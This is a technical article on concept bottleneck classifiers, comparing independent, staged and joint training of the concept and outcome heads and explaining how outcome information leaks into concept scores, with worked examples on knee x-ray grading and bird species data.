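# Training the concept head before the outcome head in interpretable classifiers

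## How a classifier with a concept head and an outcome head is built and trained

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts concepts, which are attributes people can name and check, and then predicts the outcome, or final label, from those concept predictions alone. Developers train it on examples labeled with both concepts and outcomes. Researchers built models of this type for face recognition and animal identification as early as 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which go from pixels to outcome without predicting named concepts, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by showing that a modern network could use it and be nearly as accurate as an end-to-end one.

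The running example is one of their two applications, in which a radiologist grades the severity of osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray. The concepts are ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the outcome is the grade. An end-to-end network returns only the grade, while a concept bottleneck model (CBM) also returns the ten findings from which it computes the grade. The radiologist can therefore check whether the model found a bone spur and work out what grade it would have given without one.

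### The parts and how they connect

The lowest layers of the network form the trunk, which turns raw pixels into features. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet. On top of it they put a single layer with ten outputs, one for each finding. The trunk and this layer make up the concept head, g, which takes an x-ray x and returns the concept predictions ĉ = g(x). The outcome head, f, is a small three-layer network that takes those ten numbers and returns the grade, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). To convert an existing network, a developer only has to resize one layer to one unit per concept and add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

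This is a bottleneck because f receives only ten numbers, not the image. A more familiar design puts two heads on one trunk, one for the findings and one for the grade, and both use the trunk's features. Such a model can report its findings just as accurately, but the grade does not depend on the reported findings. If a radiologist deletes the bone spur from the report, the grade does not change. A hybrid design gives the outcome head both the concepts and the image features. Editing a concept then does change the grade, but the image features form a side channel through which information about the same bone spur can still reach the outcome head.

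An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the outcome. In a true bottleneck, this correction always reaches the outcome head. The intervention acts on the model, not on the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

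Concept predictions can be soft or hard. A soft prediction is a probability, such as 0.9, or the raw score (the logit) that the network computes before converting it to a probability. A hard prediction rounds the probability to yes or no, so 0.9 and 0.6 both become "yes". The form affects how an intervention works. With probabilities, the user writes in 1 or 0. Logits have no natural value for "yes", so in their bird experiments Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". The knee findings are different because radiologists score them on ordinal scales and g predicts the score as a plain number. But the examples below treat "bone spur" as a yes-or-no concept to keep the arithmetic short.

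Later architectures allow more than one number per concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general definition in which g outputs several numbers for each concept, and a separate scoring function turns them into a probability for the user to read. Notation also varies between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) uses f for the concept head and g for the outcome head, the reverse of the usage here.

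### Three ways to train the two heads

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. L_C is the concept loss, summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the outcome loss. In the three schemes below, c denotes the true concept values, y denotes the true outcome, and sums run over the training examples.

| Scheme | Concept head | Outcome head |
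|---|---|---|
| Independent | g* minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c) | f* minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Staged | g* minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c) | f* minimises Σ L_Y(f(g*(x)), y) |
| Joint | g* and f* together minimise Σ ( L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ) | (same objective) |

In staged training, which the papers call sequential, the developer first shows the network knee x-rays, compares its ten outputs with the radiologists' readings and adjusts g until the match stops improving. The developer then freezes g so that later training cannot change its weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) includes this step in its definition of sequential training. The frozen head converts every training x-ray into ten numbers, and f learns to turn those numbers into arthritis grades, which the developer uses only at this stage.

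Independent training produces the same concept head as staged training, but f learns from the radiologists' own readings and doesn't receive g's output until test time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between training and testing, since true readings are clean and predicted ones are noisy. Staged training lets f adapt to g's errors. A smaller mismatch can remain because f learns from g's predictions on images g was trained on, where g usually makes fewer errors than on new images.

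Joint training updates f and g together. The outcome loss produces a correction signal that passes back through f into g, so the arthritis grades influence what the unit labelled "bone spur" computes. Koh and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can refine its version of the concepts to improve the prediction. The three schemes have similar accuracy on the knee data, but joint training is more accurate on the bird data.

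The weight λ determines how much the outcome loss must fall to offset a given rise in the concept loss. Suppose a knee has no bone spur, but g could help f get the grade right by raising its spur prediction from 0.1 to 0.3. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no labels (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer), this change raises the concept loss by about 0.25, from 0.105 to 0.357. With λ = 1, the change lowers the total loss if it reduces the outcome loss by more than 0.25. With λ = 0.01, a reduction of just over 0.0025 is enough. The hard prediction is "no spur" before and after the change, so the number of correct concepts stays the same.

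Koh and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the highest outcome accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data. These values are closer than they look because the formula sums the loss over concepts, so a weight of 0.01 on each of the 112 bird attributes gives a total weight of about 1.1. Comparing λ between papers therefore requires knowing whether each paper sums or averages the concept loss.

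At λ = 0 the concept loss vanishes, and what remains is an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer in the middle. At the other end, staged training is the limit of joint training as λ grows. To see why, divide the joint objective by λ, which leaves its minimum in the same place:

L_C(g(x), c) + (1/λ) L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

As λ increases, the second term shrinks and affects g less, so g approaches the minimum of the concept loss. The outcome head f appears only in the second term, so however small the factor 1/λ becomes, the best f for a given g is still the one that minimises the outcome loss on g's predictions. Staged training carries out these two steps in order, first fitting g to minimise the concept loss and then fitting f to minimise the outcome loss on g's predictions.

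Joint training with a huge λ is not always equivalent to staged training. If several settings of g reach the same lowest concept loss, as can happen when a large network fits every training label, joint training still favors the setting that improves outcome prediction, while staged training sets g without using the outcome. Training time is also finite, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that with λ above roughly 10, training focused on the concepts and could leave the outcome poorly learned. Freezing g is therefore a better way to get the staged result than raising λ.

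The choice of training scheme is separate from the choice between soft and hard concept predictions, although names in the literature often combine the two. Parisini and colleagues use "hard CBM" for independent training with yes-or-no concepts and "soft CBM" for joint training with probabilities. A staged model can pass either form to the outcome head, and much of the argument over freezing depends on which one it passes.

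### Two datasets

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study of people who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. NYU's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* catalogue page lists 4,796 participants aged 45 to 79 at recruitment, with x-rays of both knees at the start and each year afterwards. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 of these participants, each covering one knee at one visit. They kept each patient's images in a single split of the data, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

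The outcome is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. The ten concepts are joint space narrowing, plus bone spurs (osteophytes) and hardened bone (sclerosis) on both the thigh bone and the shin bone, each recorded separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other findings that the study had recorded, such as cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images and so were too rare for the network to learn.

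The labels belong to individual images, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. However, the grades also influenced some of the concept labels. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded these findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero for everyone else. As a result, most grade 0 knees could not be distinguished from grade 1 knees by their findings, so the experiments merge the two grades and use a four-level scale.

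The other dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk marked these attributes for every image. The workers were not birders, and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

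CUB's concept labels therefore describe species rather than individual photographs, so they can contain information about the outcome. In addition, Caltech warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet, where most trunks are first trained, so a trunk may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. For both reasons, results on CUB deserve more caution than results on OAI, although papers on CBMs use CUB for comparison more often than any other dataset.

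### Measuring what a concept prediction contains

Two quantities from information theory define exactly when a concept prediction contains too much information. The entropy of the outcome, H(Y), is the average uncertainty about it, in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is the amount by which learning the concept C reduces that uncertainty, where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains once C is known. In an invented example of 100 knees, half have severe arthritis and half have mild arthritis.

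| Group | Knees | Soft prediction for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|
| Spur, severe | 40 | 0.95 |
| Spur, mild | 10 | 0.85 |
| No spur, severe | 10 | 0.15 |
| No spur, mild | 40 | 0.05 |

The outcome Y has entropy H(Y) = 1 bit. Given the true concept C, the remaining entropy is H(Y|C) = 0.72 bits, so I(C;Y) = 0.28 bits. Given the soft prediction Ĉ, it is H(Y|Ĉ) = 0 bits, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit.

Whether a spur is truly present predicts severity correctly for 80 knees in 100. The soft prediction determines severity completely, because each of its four values occurs with only one outcome. The extra 0.72 bits are leakage, which is information in a concept prediction beyond what the true concept value contains. Rounding the predictions to yes or no would bring the information about severity back to 0.28 bits.

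Espinosa Zarlenga et al. and Parisini et al. both distinguish two kinds of leakage. The table shows concept-task leakage, in which a concept's prediction contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does, so I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). In inter-concept leakage, the prediction contains more information about a different concept than the true concept does. For instance, the spur prediction might be more informative than real spurs about whether the joint space is narrow.

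Outcome information usually leaks because the concept set is incomplete. A concept set is complete if the input adds nothing about the outcome once all the true concept values are known. In symbols, this is I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, where the bar again means "given". The single concept in the table is far from complete. The ten OAI findings should come much closer, since radiologists use them directly when they assign the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant attribute in advance.

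### Two meanings of "label leakage", and what is at stake for the reader

In everyday machine learning, "label leakage" or "target leakage" usually refers to a fault in the dataset where an input column contains the answer or something that follows from it. For example, a table of knee patients might include the date of any knee replacement. A model that predicts severe arthritis from that column will score well in tests but fail on new patients, for whom the column is still empty.

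Leakage in concept models is a different fault. During training, the concept prediction picks up information about the outcome from the x-ray itself. New patients' x-rays will contain this information too, so the model's accuracy is real. But the concept prediction is mislabelled, because it no longer represents only the concept. This second meaning of leakage is the one that matters for the choice between joint and staged training.

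An overseer who reads "bone spur: 0.9" needs that number to be about bone spurs. In the invented example, a radiologist would read both 0.95 and 0.85 as "yes, there is a spur", but an outcome head trained on these values would turn 0.95 into "severe" and 0.85 into "mild". If she looks at one of the ten mild knees and confirms the spur by setting its value to 1, the grade is likely to jump to "severe", because the nearest value in the outcome head's training data is 0.95. Confirming a concept that the model had already predicted correctly would then make the predicted grade wrong.

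In a clinical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a clinician can no longer tell from the displayed concepts why it recommends a treatment, and correcting the tumour grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to tumour grade. This leakage can also mislead researchers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease using the concept "increased tremors". If the predicted tremor probability is a strong predictor of the disease, a reader might conclude that tremors and Parkinson's are strongly associated in the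 data. With leakage that conclusion does not follow, because the probability may be predictive due to information other than tremors.

Ordinary checks on a classifier are poor at finding this problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young", and notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance. Concept accuracy does not reliably reveal it either, since the spur predictions in the table are correct for all 100 knees when rounded to yes or no.

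## The case for training the concept head first and freezing it

The main argument for staged training is that outcome labels cannot distort a concept score if they never influence the concept head. In joint training, they influence it at every step. Accuracy figures rarely reveal the distortion, so a developer who wants to prevent it has to block that influence before training starts.

### How the outcome loss moves a concept score

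Let z be the logit for "bone spur" on one training x-ray. At each step, training computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as z rises, and adjusts the network's weights so that z moves the other way. A positive gradient lowers the score and a negative gradient raises it. Under joint training, the gradient on z has two parts:

λ · dL_C/dz + dL_Y/dz

The first part comes from the concept loss and the second from the outcome loss. For every weight in g that affects z, including those in the trunk, the gradient is this sum multiplied by the weight's effect on z. In staged training, g receives only the concept part, because the developer freezes g before creating f.

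With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, dL_C/dz equals σ(z) − c, the predicted probability minus the true value. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit to a probability. Suppose f multiplies z by a weight w to get the logit for "severe arthritis". Then dL_Y/dz equals w(σ(wz) − y), the error in the outcome prediction times the weight f gives to the concept. The true concept value c does not appear in this expression, so the outcome loss moves the spur score in whichever direction improves the grade prediction, whether or not the knee has a spur.

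In an invented example, a knee has no spur (c = 0) but severe arthritis (y = 1). The spur logit is −1 and w is 2, so the outcome logit is −2.

| | Predicted probability | True value | Gradient on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.269 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Outcome | 0.119 | 1 | 2 × (0.119 − 1) = −1.762 |

With λ = 1 the two gradients add up to −1.493, so the next training step raises the spur score of a knee that has no spur. To prevent this, λ must exceed 1.762/0.269, or about 6.5. That threshold applies only to this score and this outcome head. If w grows to 4, the outcome gradient becomes −3.93 and the threshold rises to about 14.6. Joint training keeps changing w, so a developer cannot work out a safe λ in advance.

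If w stays at 2 and the network can adjust this one score freely, z settles where the two parts of the gradient cancel.

| λ | Spur probability at which the score settles | Hard prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | spur (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.60 | spur (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.19 | no spur (right) |
| 100 | 0.02 | no spur (right) |

The concept loss alone would drive the probability towards 0. Once λ exceeds 2, the hard prediction is correct, so concept accuracy does not reveal a problem. But the probability settles higher than it would for a mild knee without a spur, where both parts of the gradient push it towards 0. This gap between severe and mild knees is concept-task leakage. It is roughly 2/λ for large λ, so raising λ narrows the gap without closing it.

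Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. In one synthetic task with two yes-or-no concepts, the outcome was "yes" if either concept was present. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the outcome and with the second concept. At λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the outcome than like the concept they were supposed to represent. Across several datasets, leakage fell as λ rose from low values, but it levelled off above zero.

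The outcome gradient is largest on examples where f cannot yet predict the outcome from the concepts. It stays large when the concept set is incomplete, because some outcomes then depend on information that no concept covers. When Parisini and colleagues removed a sizeable share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and λ. An outcome head that is too simple has a similar effect. They also trained joint models with a linear outcome head, which can only add up weighted concepts. Tasks that did not fit this form produced more leakage than tasks that did in 7 of 9 combinations, because the concept scores shifted to encode what f could not compute. Under staged training, a missing concept or an overly simple f lowers outcome accuracy but cannot change g.

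### Knee models with a single concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested joint training on the knee x-rays. For each of the ten findings, they trained a joint, a staged and an independent model whose bottleneck held only that finding. They compared these with a "concept oracle", an outcome head that receives the radiologist's true reading instead of a prediction. The oracle and the independent model use the same outcome head, so they differ only in whether that head receives true or predicted values at test time.

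The table shows the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predicted grade on the merged four-level scale. A lower RMSE is better. Each figure is an average over five random initialisations, and all standard deviations were below 0.01.

| Concept given to the model | Joint | Staged | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
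| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint models beat the oracle on every concept, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 against 0.59 to 0.80. This is a sign of leakage. A predictor given only one true finding can do no better than return the average grade of knees with that reading, which is what a well-fitted oracle does. A predicted finding that contained nothing more would do no better, and usually worse, because some predictions are wrong. The joint models' lower errors therefore mean that their concept scores contain information about the grade that the findings do not.

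The joint models' errors also barely depend on which finding they received. Concept 10 is one of the two weakest predictors when f receives its true value (0.80), yet the joint model built on it has the lowest error of the ten (0.44). Koh and colleagues measured the same error for an end-to-end network with no concepts. The single unit in that joint model is named after a clinical finding but mainly carries information about the grade.

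Staged and independent models stay much closer to the oracle than joint models do. Averaged over the ten concepts, the joint models' error is 0.22 lower than the oracle's, and the staged models' error is 0.05 lower. The staged models have slightly lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts. Part of that difference may be legitimate, because most of these findings are coarse scores from one radiologist, and a network's continuous prediction can be more precise than the label. But some of it may be leakage that remains after freezing.

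This experiment is an extreme case because the whole outcome gradient passes through one score. Margeloiu and colleagues also point out that the result depends on λ, which they set to 1, following Koh and colleagues. With all ten findings, the comparison cannot detect leakage because the oracle's error is only 0.16, and a joint model could leak heavily and still do much worse than that. The staged and joint models tie at 0.42 in the same row, so staging does not always increase error. The ten true findings almost determine the grade, and most of the remaining error comes from predicting them. Koh and colleagues found that a staged model trained on about a quarter of the knee data performed about as well as an end-to-end network trained on all of it.

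In a second test, Margeloiu and colleagues checked whether outcome predictions depend on the concepts that ought to matter. They used integrated gradients, which scores each input's contribution to a prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. For the bird models, they used R² to compare the resulting saliency maps with those of the concept oracle. R² is 1 when one map predicts the other perfectly and 0 when it does not predict it at all.

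| Models compared | R² between saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Oracle and staged | 0.47 ± 0.04 |
| Oracle and joint | 0.24 ± 0.07 |
| Staged and joint | 0.07 ± 0.04 |

The staged model is closer to the oracle than the joint model, but still far from it. Margeloiu and colleagues count this against both schemes and suggest that independent training may be the only one that meets the aims of a concept bottleneck. In their maps from concepts back to pixels, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, in both the joint and the independent model. Independent and staged training produce the same g, so freezing does not fix this. Margeloiu and colleagues add that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, which makes the maps weaker evidence than the error table.

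### A controlled comparison on birds

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the outcome loss by keeping the architecture the same. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used BagNet-33, a network that computes each feature from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, with a separate output head for each concept. They trained one version on concept labels alone and another on both concept and species labels. They then froze each version's concept scores and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from them. The probe's accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain.

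| Training of the concept head | Species accuracy of the probe | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels only | 42.8% | 90.4% |
| Concept and species labels | 55.0% | 70.6% |

Adding the species loss increased the species information in the scores and made them much worse at predicting the concepts. The experiment used three random seeds, and the jointly trained version varied considerably between them, with standard deviations of 4.3 points for species and 3.2 for concepts. Both effects are much larger than these deviations.

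Joint training does not always reduce concept accuracy this much. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the joint model had a slightly lower concept error than the staged one, 3.1% against 3.4%. In their knee experiments, its error was slightly higher, 0.543 against 0.527. Their trunks could use the whole image, and a network restricted to small patches may have fewer ways to reduce both losses at once. Because joint training can raise or lower concept accuracy, the case for freezing rests mainly on what the concept scores contain besides information about the concepts.

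CUB's species-level concept labels also make it an imperfect test of freezing. Saralajew and colleagues note that a model could get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, and a concept head can learn to do this without any outcome gradient.

### The staged procedure

For the knee x-rays, a careful version of staged training runs as follows.

1. Split the data by patient into training, validation and test sets.
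2. Train g on the x-rays and concept labels until the concept loss on the validation set stops falling.
3. Keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, with the lowest concept loss on the validation set. Do not consult the grades.
4. Freeze g.
5. Compute concept predictions, preferably for x-rays on which g was not fitted.
6. Train f to predict the grade from those predictions, and use outcome accuracy to choose among versions of f only.

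Some developers fix the number of training passes instead of waiting for the loss to level off. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which uses concept models to find groups of inputs on which a classifier fails, trains g for 20 passes and then f for 15 on MNIST-Sum, a task built from handwritten digits. A fixed schedule is simpler, but a developer still has to check that g has finished learning, because training f afterward does not improve g.

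An optional step between the third and fourth is calibration, which adjusts the concept probabilities so that, among x-rays given a spur probability of 0.8, about 80% have a spur. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) calibrate the concept head before fitting decision trees to its output, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Calibration gives a rule such as "if the spur probability exceeds 0.8" a meaning that a radiologist can check. Ragkousis and Parbhoo argue that joint training undermines this, because the outcome head can change the probabilities until they no longer reflect the network's confidence in the concept.

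The two stages also need different labels. Training g requires x-rays with concept labels, and training f requires x-rays with grades, so a hospital can use images that have only one kind of label. A single frozen g can also serve several outcome heads. Ragkousis and Parbhoo train their concept head once, then fit a series of small trees to different subsets of the data. Joint training would produce a new concept head for each new outcome, and "bone spur" could mean something slightly different in each.

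Staged models can be accurate on the birds too. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model with nested outcome heads, each using a longer part of one ordered list of concepts. A strictly staged version reached 72.09% species accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.75% with all 112. The paper calls this protocol "zero-leakage", which is too strong, since Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that a staged model's soft predictions can leak.

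### What "frozen" has to cover

Freezing has to cover the trunk as well as the final concept layer. In Koh and colleagues' knee models, training adjusts the last 12 convolutional layers of the trunk along with the concept layer. If a developer locked the concept layer but let the outcome loss adjust those 12 layers, the features would change, and so would the spur score. The same happens if someone later attaches another outcome head to the trunk and fine-tunes both.

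Some parts of a network change without any gradient. Batch normalisation layers, which ResNet-18 contains, rescale features using running averages of their mean and variance. In training mode, these averages update whenever images pass through the network, even if the developer has switched gradients off. The averages do not use outcome labels directly, but they depend on which images the second stage uses, so they depend on the outcome if the developer balances those images by severity. Putting g in evaluation mode stops the updates. A simple safeguard is to compute the concept predictions once in that mode, save them as a table and train f on the table, so that nothing in the second stage can change g.

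Model selection is a less obvious way for outcome information to reach g. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints of g with similar concept losses and keeps the one that gives the best grades. Although g receives no outcome gradient, this choice favours the checkpoint whose concept errors happen to help predict the outcome. A choice among 20 checkpoints can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the outcome labels in total, whereas joint training passes on outcome information at every step. Selecting by concept loss avoids even this small leak and has no drawback. Concept loss is a better criterion than concept accuracy because it reflects small drifts in a score that rounding hides.

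Published practice varies in the measure used to stop training or select weights. Saralajew and colleagues stop training based on concept accuracy on the validation set. Koh and colleagues also used concept accuracy to select the concept part of their staged models for the birds, but for the knees they describe keeping the weights with the lowest error on the grade for all models.

Freezing also differs from blocking the gradient of one loss. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the outcome prediction worse. In some runs, a stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant when computing gradients, keeps this penalty from changing the concept head directly. These models are still jointly trained, because the ordinary outcome loss continues to train the concept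 head, and the checkpoint rule uses the full combined loss. A stop-gradient has the same protective effect as freezing only if it blocks the gradients that reach the concept head from every loss that depends on the outcome.

Training g to convergence before joint training also gives no lasting protection if g then receives outcome gradients. At convergence the concept gradient is close to zero, so almost nothing opposes the outcome loss when the developer adds it. Suppose concept training had brought the knee in the earlier example to z = −4, a spur probability of 0.018. The concept gradient would be 0.018 and the outcome gradient about −2.0, so λ would have to exceed 111 to keep the score from rising. With λ = 1 and w still at 2, the probability would rise back to 0.60, the same value that joint training reaches from any other starting point.

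### Which predictions the outcome head should learn from

Once g is frozen, the developer has to decide what f learns from. If f is trained independently, it learns from true readings but receives g's imperfect predictions at test time. The invented set of 100 knees illustrates the effect of this mismatch. Severe arthritis is present in 40 of the 50 knees with a spur and 10 of the 50 without one, so f learns that a spur means an 80% chance of severe arthritis.

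Suppose that g is wrong about one new knee in five, regardless of severity, and passes hard predictions to the outcome head. Of the 50 new knees that g marks as having a spur, 40 have one, and 32 of those are severe. The other 10 have no spur, and 2 of those are severe. The correct probability that a marked knee is severe is therefore 34 in 50, or 68%. The independently trained head overstates this risk because it treats every predicted spur as a real one.

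Staged training corrects this only if g's errors are as common in f's training data as they will be on new patients. If g is wrong on only 2% of the knees it was trained on, an outcome head trained on those same knees will barely adjust for g's errors.

| What f learns from | Chance of severe arthritis that f assigns to "spur" |
|---|---|
| True readings (independent training) | 80% |
| Predictions on g's own training knees, 2% wrong | 79% |
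| Predictions on knees new to g, 20% wrong | 68% |

If g fits its training labels perfectly, its predictions on those examples equal the labels, so staged training gives the same f as independent training. Zhang and colleagues say that staged training avoids the mismatch, but that holds only when g makes errors about as often on its training data as on new data.

Cross-fitting removes the problem. The developer divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains a concept head on four of them and uses it to predict the concepts for the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every x-ray a prediction from a head that was not trained on it, and f learns from these predictions. The developer then trains a final g on all the training patients and freezes it for use. Stacked generalisation, an older technique in which one model learns from the predictions of others, uses the same method. *Optimized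 Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a statistics paper on deciding which data points to label, gives the general rule that the predictor applied to an observation must be trained without that observation's label. In concept models, that label is the concept label, since g never uses the outcome.

All of a patient's images have to go in the same group. The knee data contain almost nine observations per patient, so a random split of images would put images of the same knee, taken a year apart, on both sides. Cross-fitting also takes six training runs for g instead of one, and the five temporary heads may put their scores on slightly different scales, though calibration can reduce the difference. Each temporary head learns from only 80% of the patients, so it makes slightly more errors than the final g, which leaves a small mismatch in the opposite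 direction.

An option that needs less computation is to train g on one set of patients and f on another. This suits the knee model, whose outcome head has only about 3,000 weights and needs far less data than the trunk. It is harder when data are scarce. Koh and colleagues retrained their final bird models on the training and validation images together, so g had already used every labelled image outside the test set.

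Their results suggest that the mismatch matters more when concepts are hard to predict. On the bird task, where concept error is about 3%, the independent and staged models have nearly the same species error rates, 24.0% and 24.3%. On the knee task, where the typical concept error is about half a standard deviation, the independent model's error on the grade is 0.435 and the staged model's is 0.418. This difference may be due to chance, because the independent model's error varied between runs (± 0.024).

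Independent training fits the outcome head f to true concept values, so f can't learn what small variations in g's scores might reveal about the outcome. It also handles corrected concepts well, because it was trained on true values. Staged training exposes f to g's errors, but it also lets f exploit anything else that g's soft scores contain. Independent training is safer when g is already very accurate, since its predictions then differ little from the true concepts, but staged training with cross-fitted predictions should give better-calibrated outcome predictions when g makes frequent errors.

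## The case for training both heads together

When the concept head is frozen, the outcome head can adjust for how often the concept head is wrong but cannot correct individual errors. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 knees that g marks as having a bone spur have none. Staged training lowers f's estimate of severe arthritis for all 50, but f cannot learn which 10 are wrong because it receives the same "yes" for every one. The x-rays may show which knees have no spur, but only g has access to them. Supporters of joint training therefore want the outcome labels to help train g.

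### What outcome labels can add

In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) attribute the accuracy of joint models to the outcome loss passing back through the concept head, which lets the model encode information about the outcome in its concept predictions. Their method aims to use more of this information. Critics of joint training call the same mechanism leakage. The two sides disagree over whether the extra information improves the concept predictions or only makes them more useful to the outcome head.

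Some of the benefit could be legitimate. A concept loss that weights all concepts equally penalizes errors on a finding that barely affects the grade as much as errors on one that decides it. The outcome gradient on a score is proportional to the weight f gives that concept, so joint training has the strongest effect on the concepts that matter most. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained independent models on bird data with deliberately corrupted labels and identified the concepts whose accuracy fell by more than the average. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the outcome head were all in this group. A concept head trained alone can therefore do worst on the concepts that the outcome depends on most.

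Concept labels are also often less reliable than outcome labels. In the knee data, two radiologists graded every x-ray, and a third reader stepped in when they disagreed about whether the knee had reached grade 2. Two radiologists also read joint space narrowing, but only one recorded each of the other eight findings. In the bird data, a single crowdworker supplied each attribute label. Koh and colleagues cleaned these labels by majority vote, which also made them coarser because it ignores plumage differences between males and females or between young and adult birds. A concept head trained only to match such labels also learns their errors.

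Outcome labels can also be more plentiful than concept labels. In the knee study, every participant has a grade, but many lack radiologists' readings for most of the findings. Joint training can use an x-ray that has only a grade to improve g by omitting the concept loss for that image. However, nothing in the loss for that image then ties its spur score to actual spurs. If one x-ray in ten has concept labels, λ = 1 has the average effect of λ = 0.1. Scarce concept labels therefore strengthen the case for joint training but also increase the risk of leakage.

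### The results of 2020

The main evidence for joint training is still the comparison by Koh and colleagues. Their end-to-end network does not predict concepts, so they measured its concept errors by fitting linear probes to its internal features.

| Training | Outcome error, birds | Concept error, birds | Outcome RMSE, knees | Concept RMSE, knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
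| Staged | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| End-to-end | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

On the bird data, joint training cuts the outcome error by 4.4 percentage points compared with staged training and closes about two-thirds of the gap to the end-to-end network. This difference is much larger than the variation between runs. On the knee data, joint and staged training tie, and both do better than the end-to-end network. The true findings almost determine the grade, so the outcome labels could add little.

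A model with no bottleneck, which used the concepts only as an additional training loss, did better still on the birds, with an error of 16.2%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would choose that design, so the argument for joint training is that it keeps the bottleneck while losing less accuracy.

Joint training also has the lowest concept error in the table on the bird data, which suggests that it does not harm the concepts. But concept accuracy tests only whether the right answer can be read from a score, not what else the score contains. In the one-concept knee models, a score named after a finding mostly encoded the grade.

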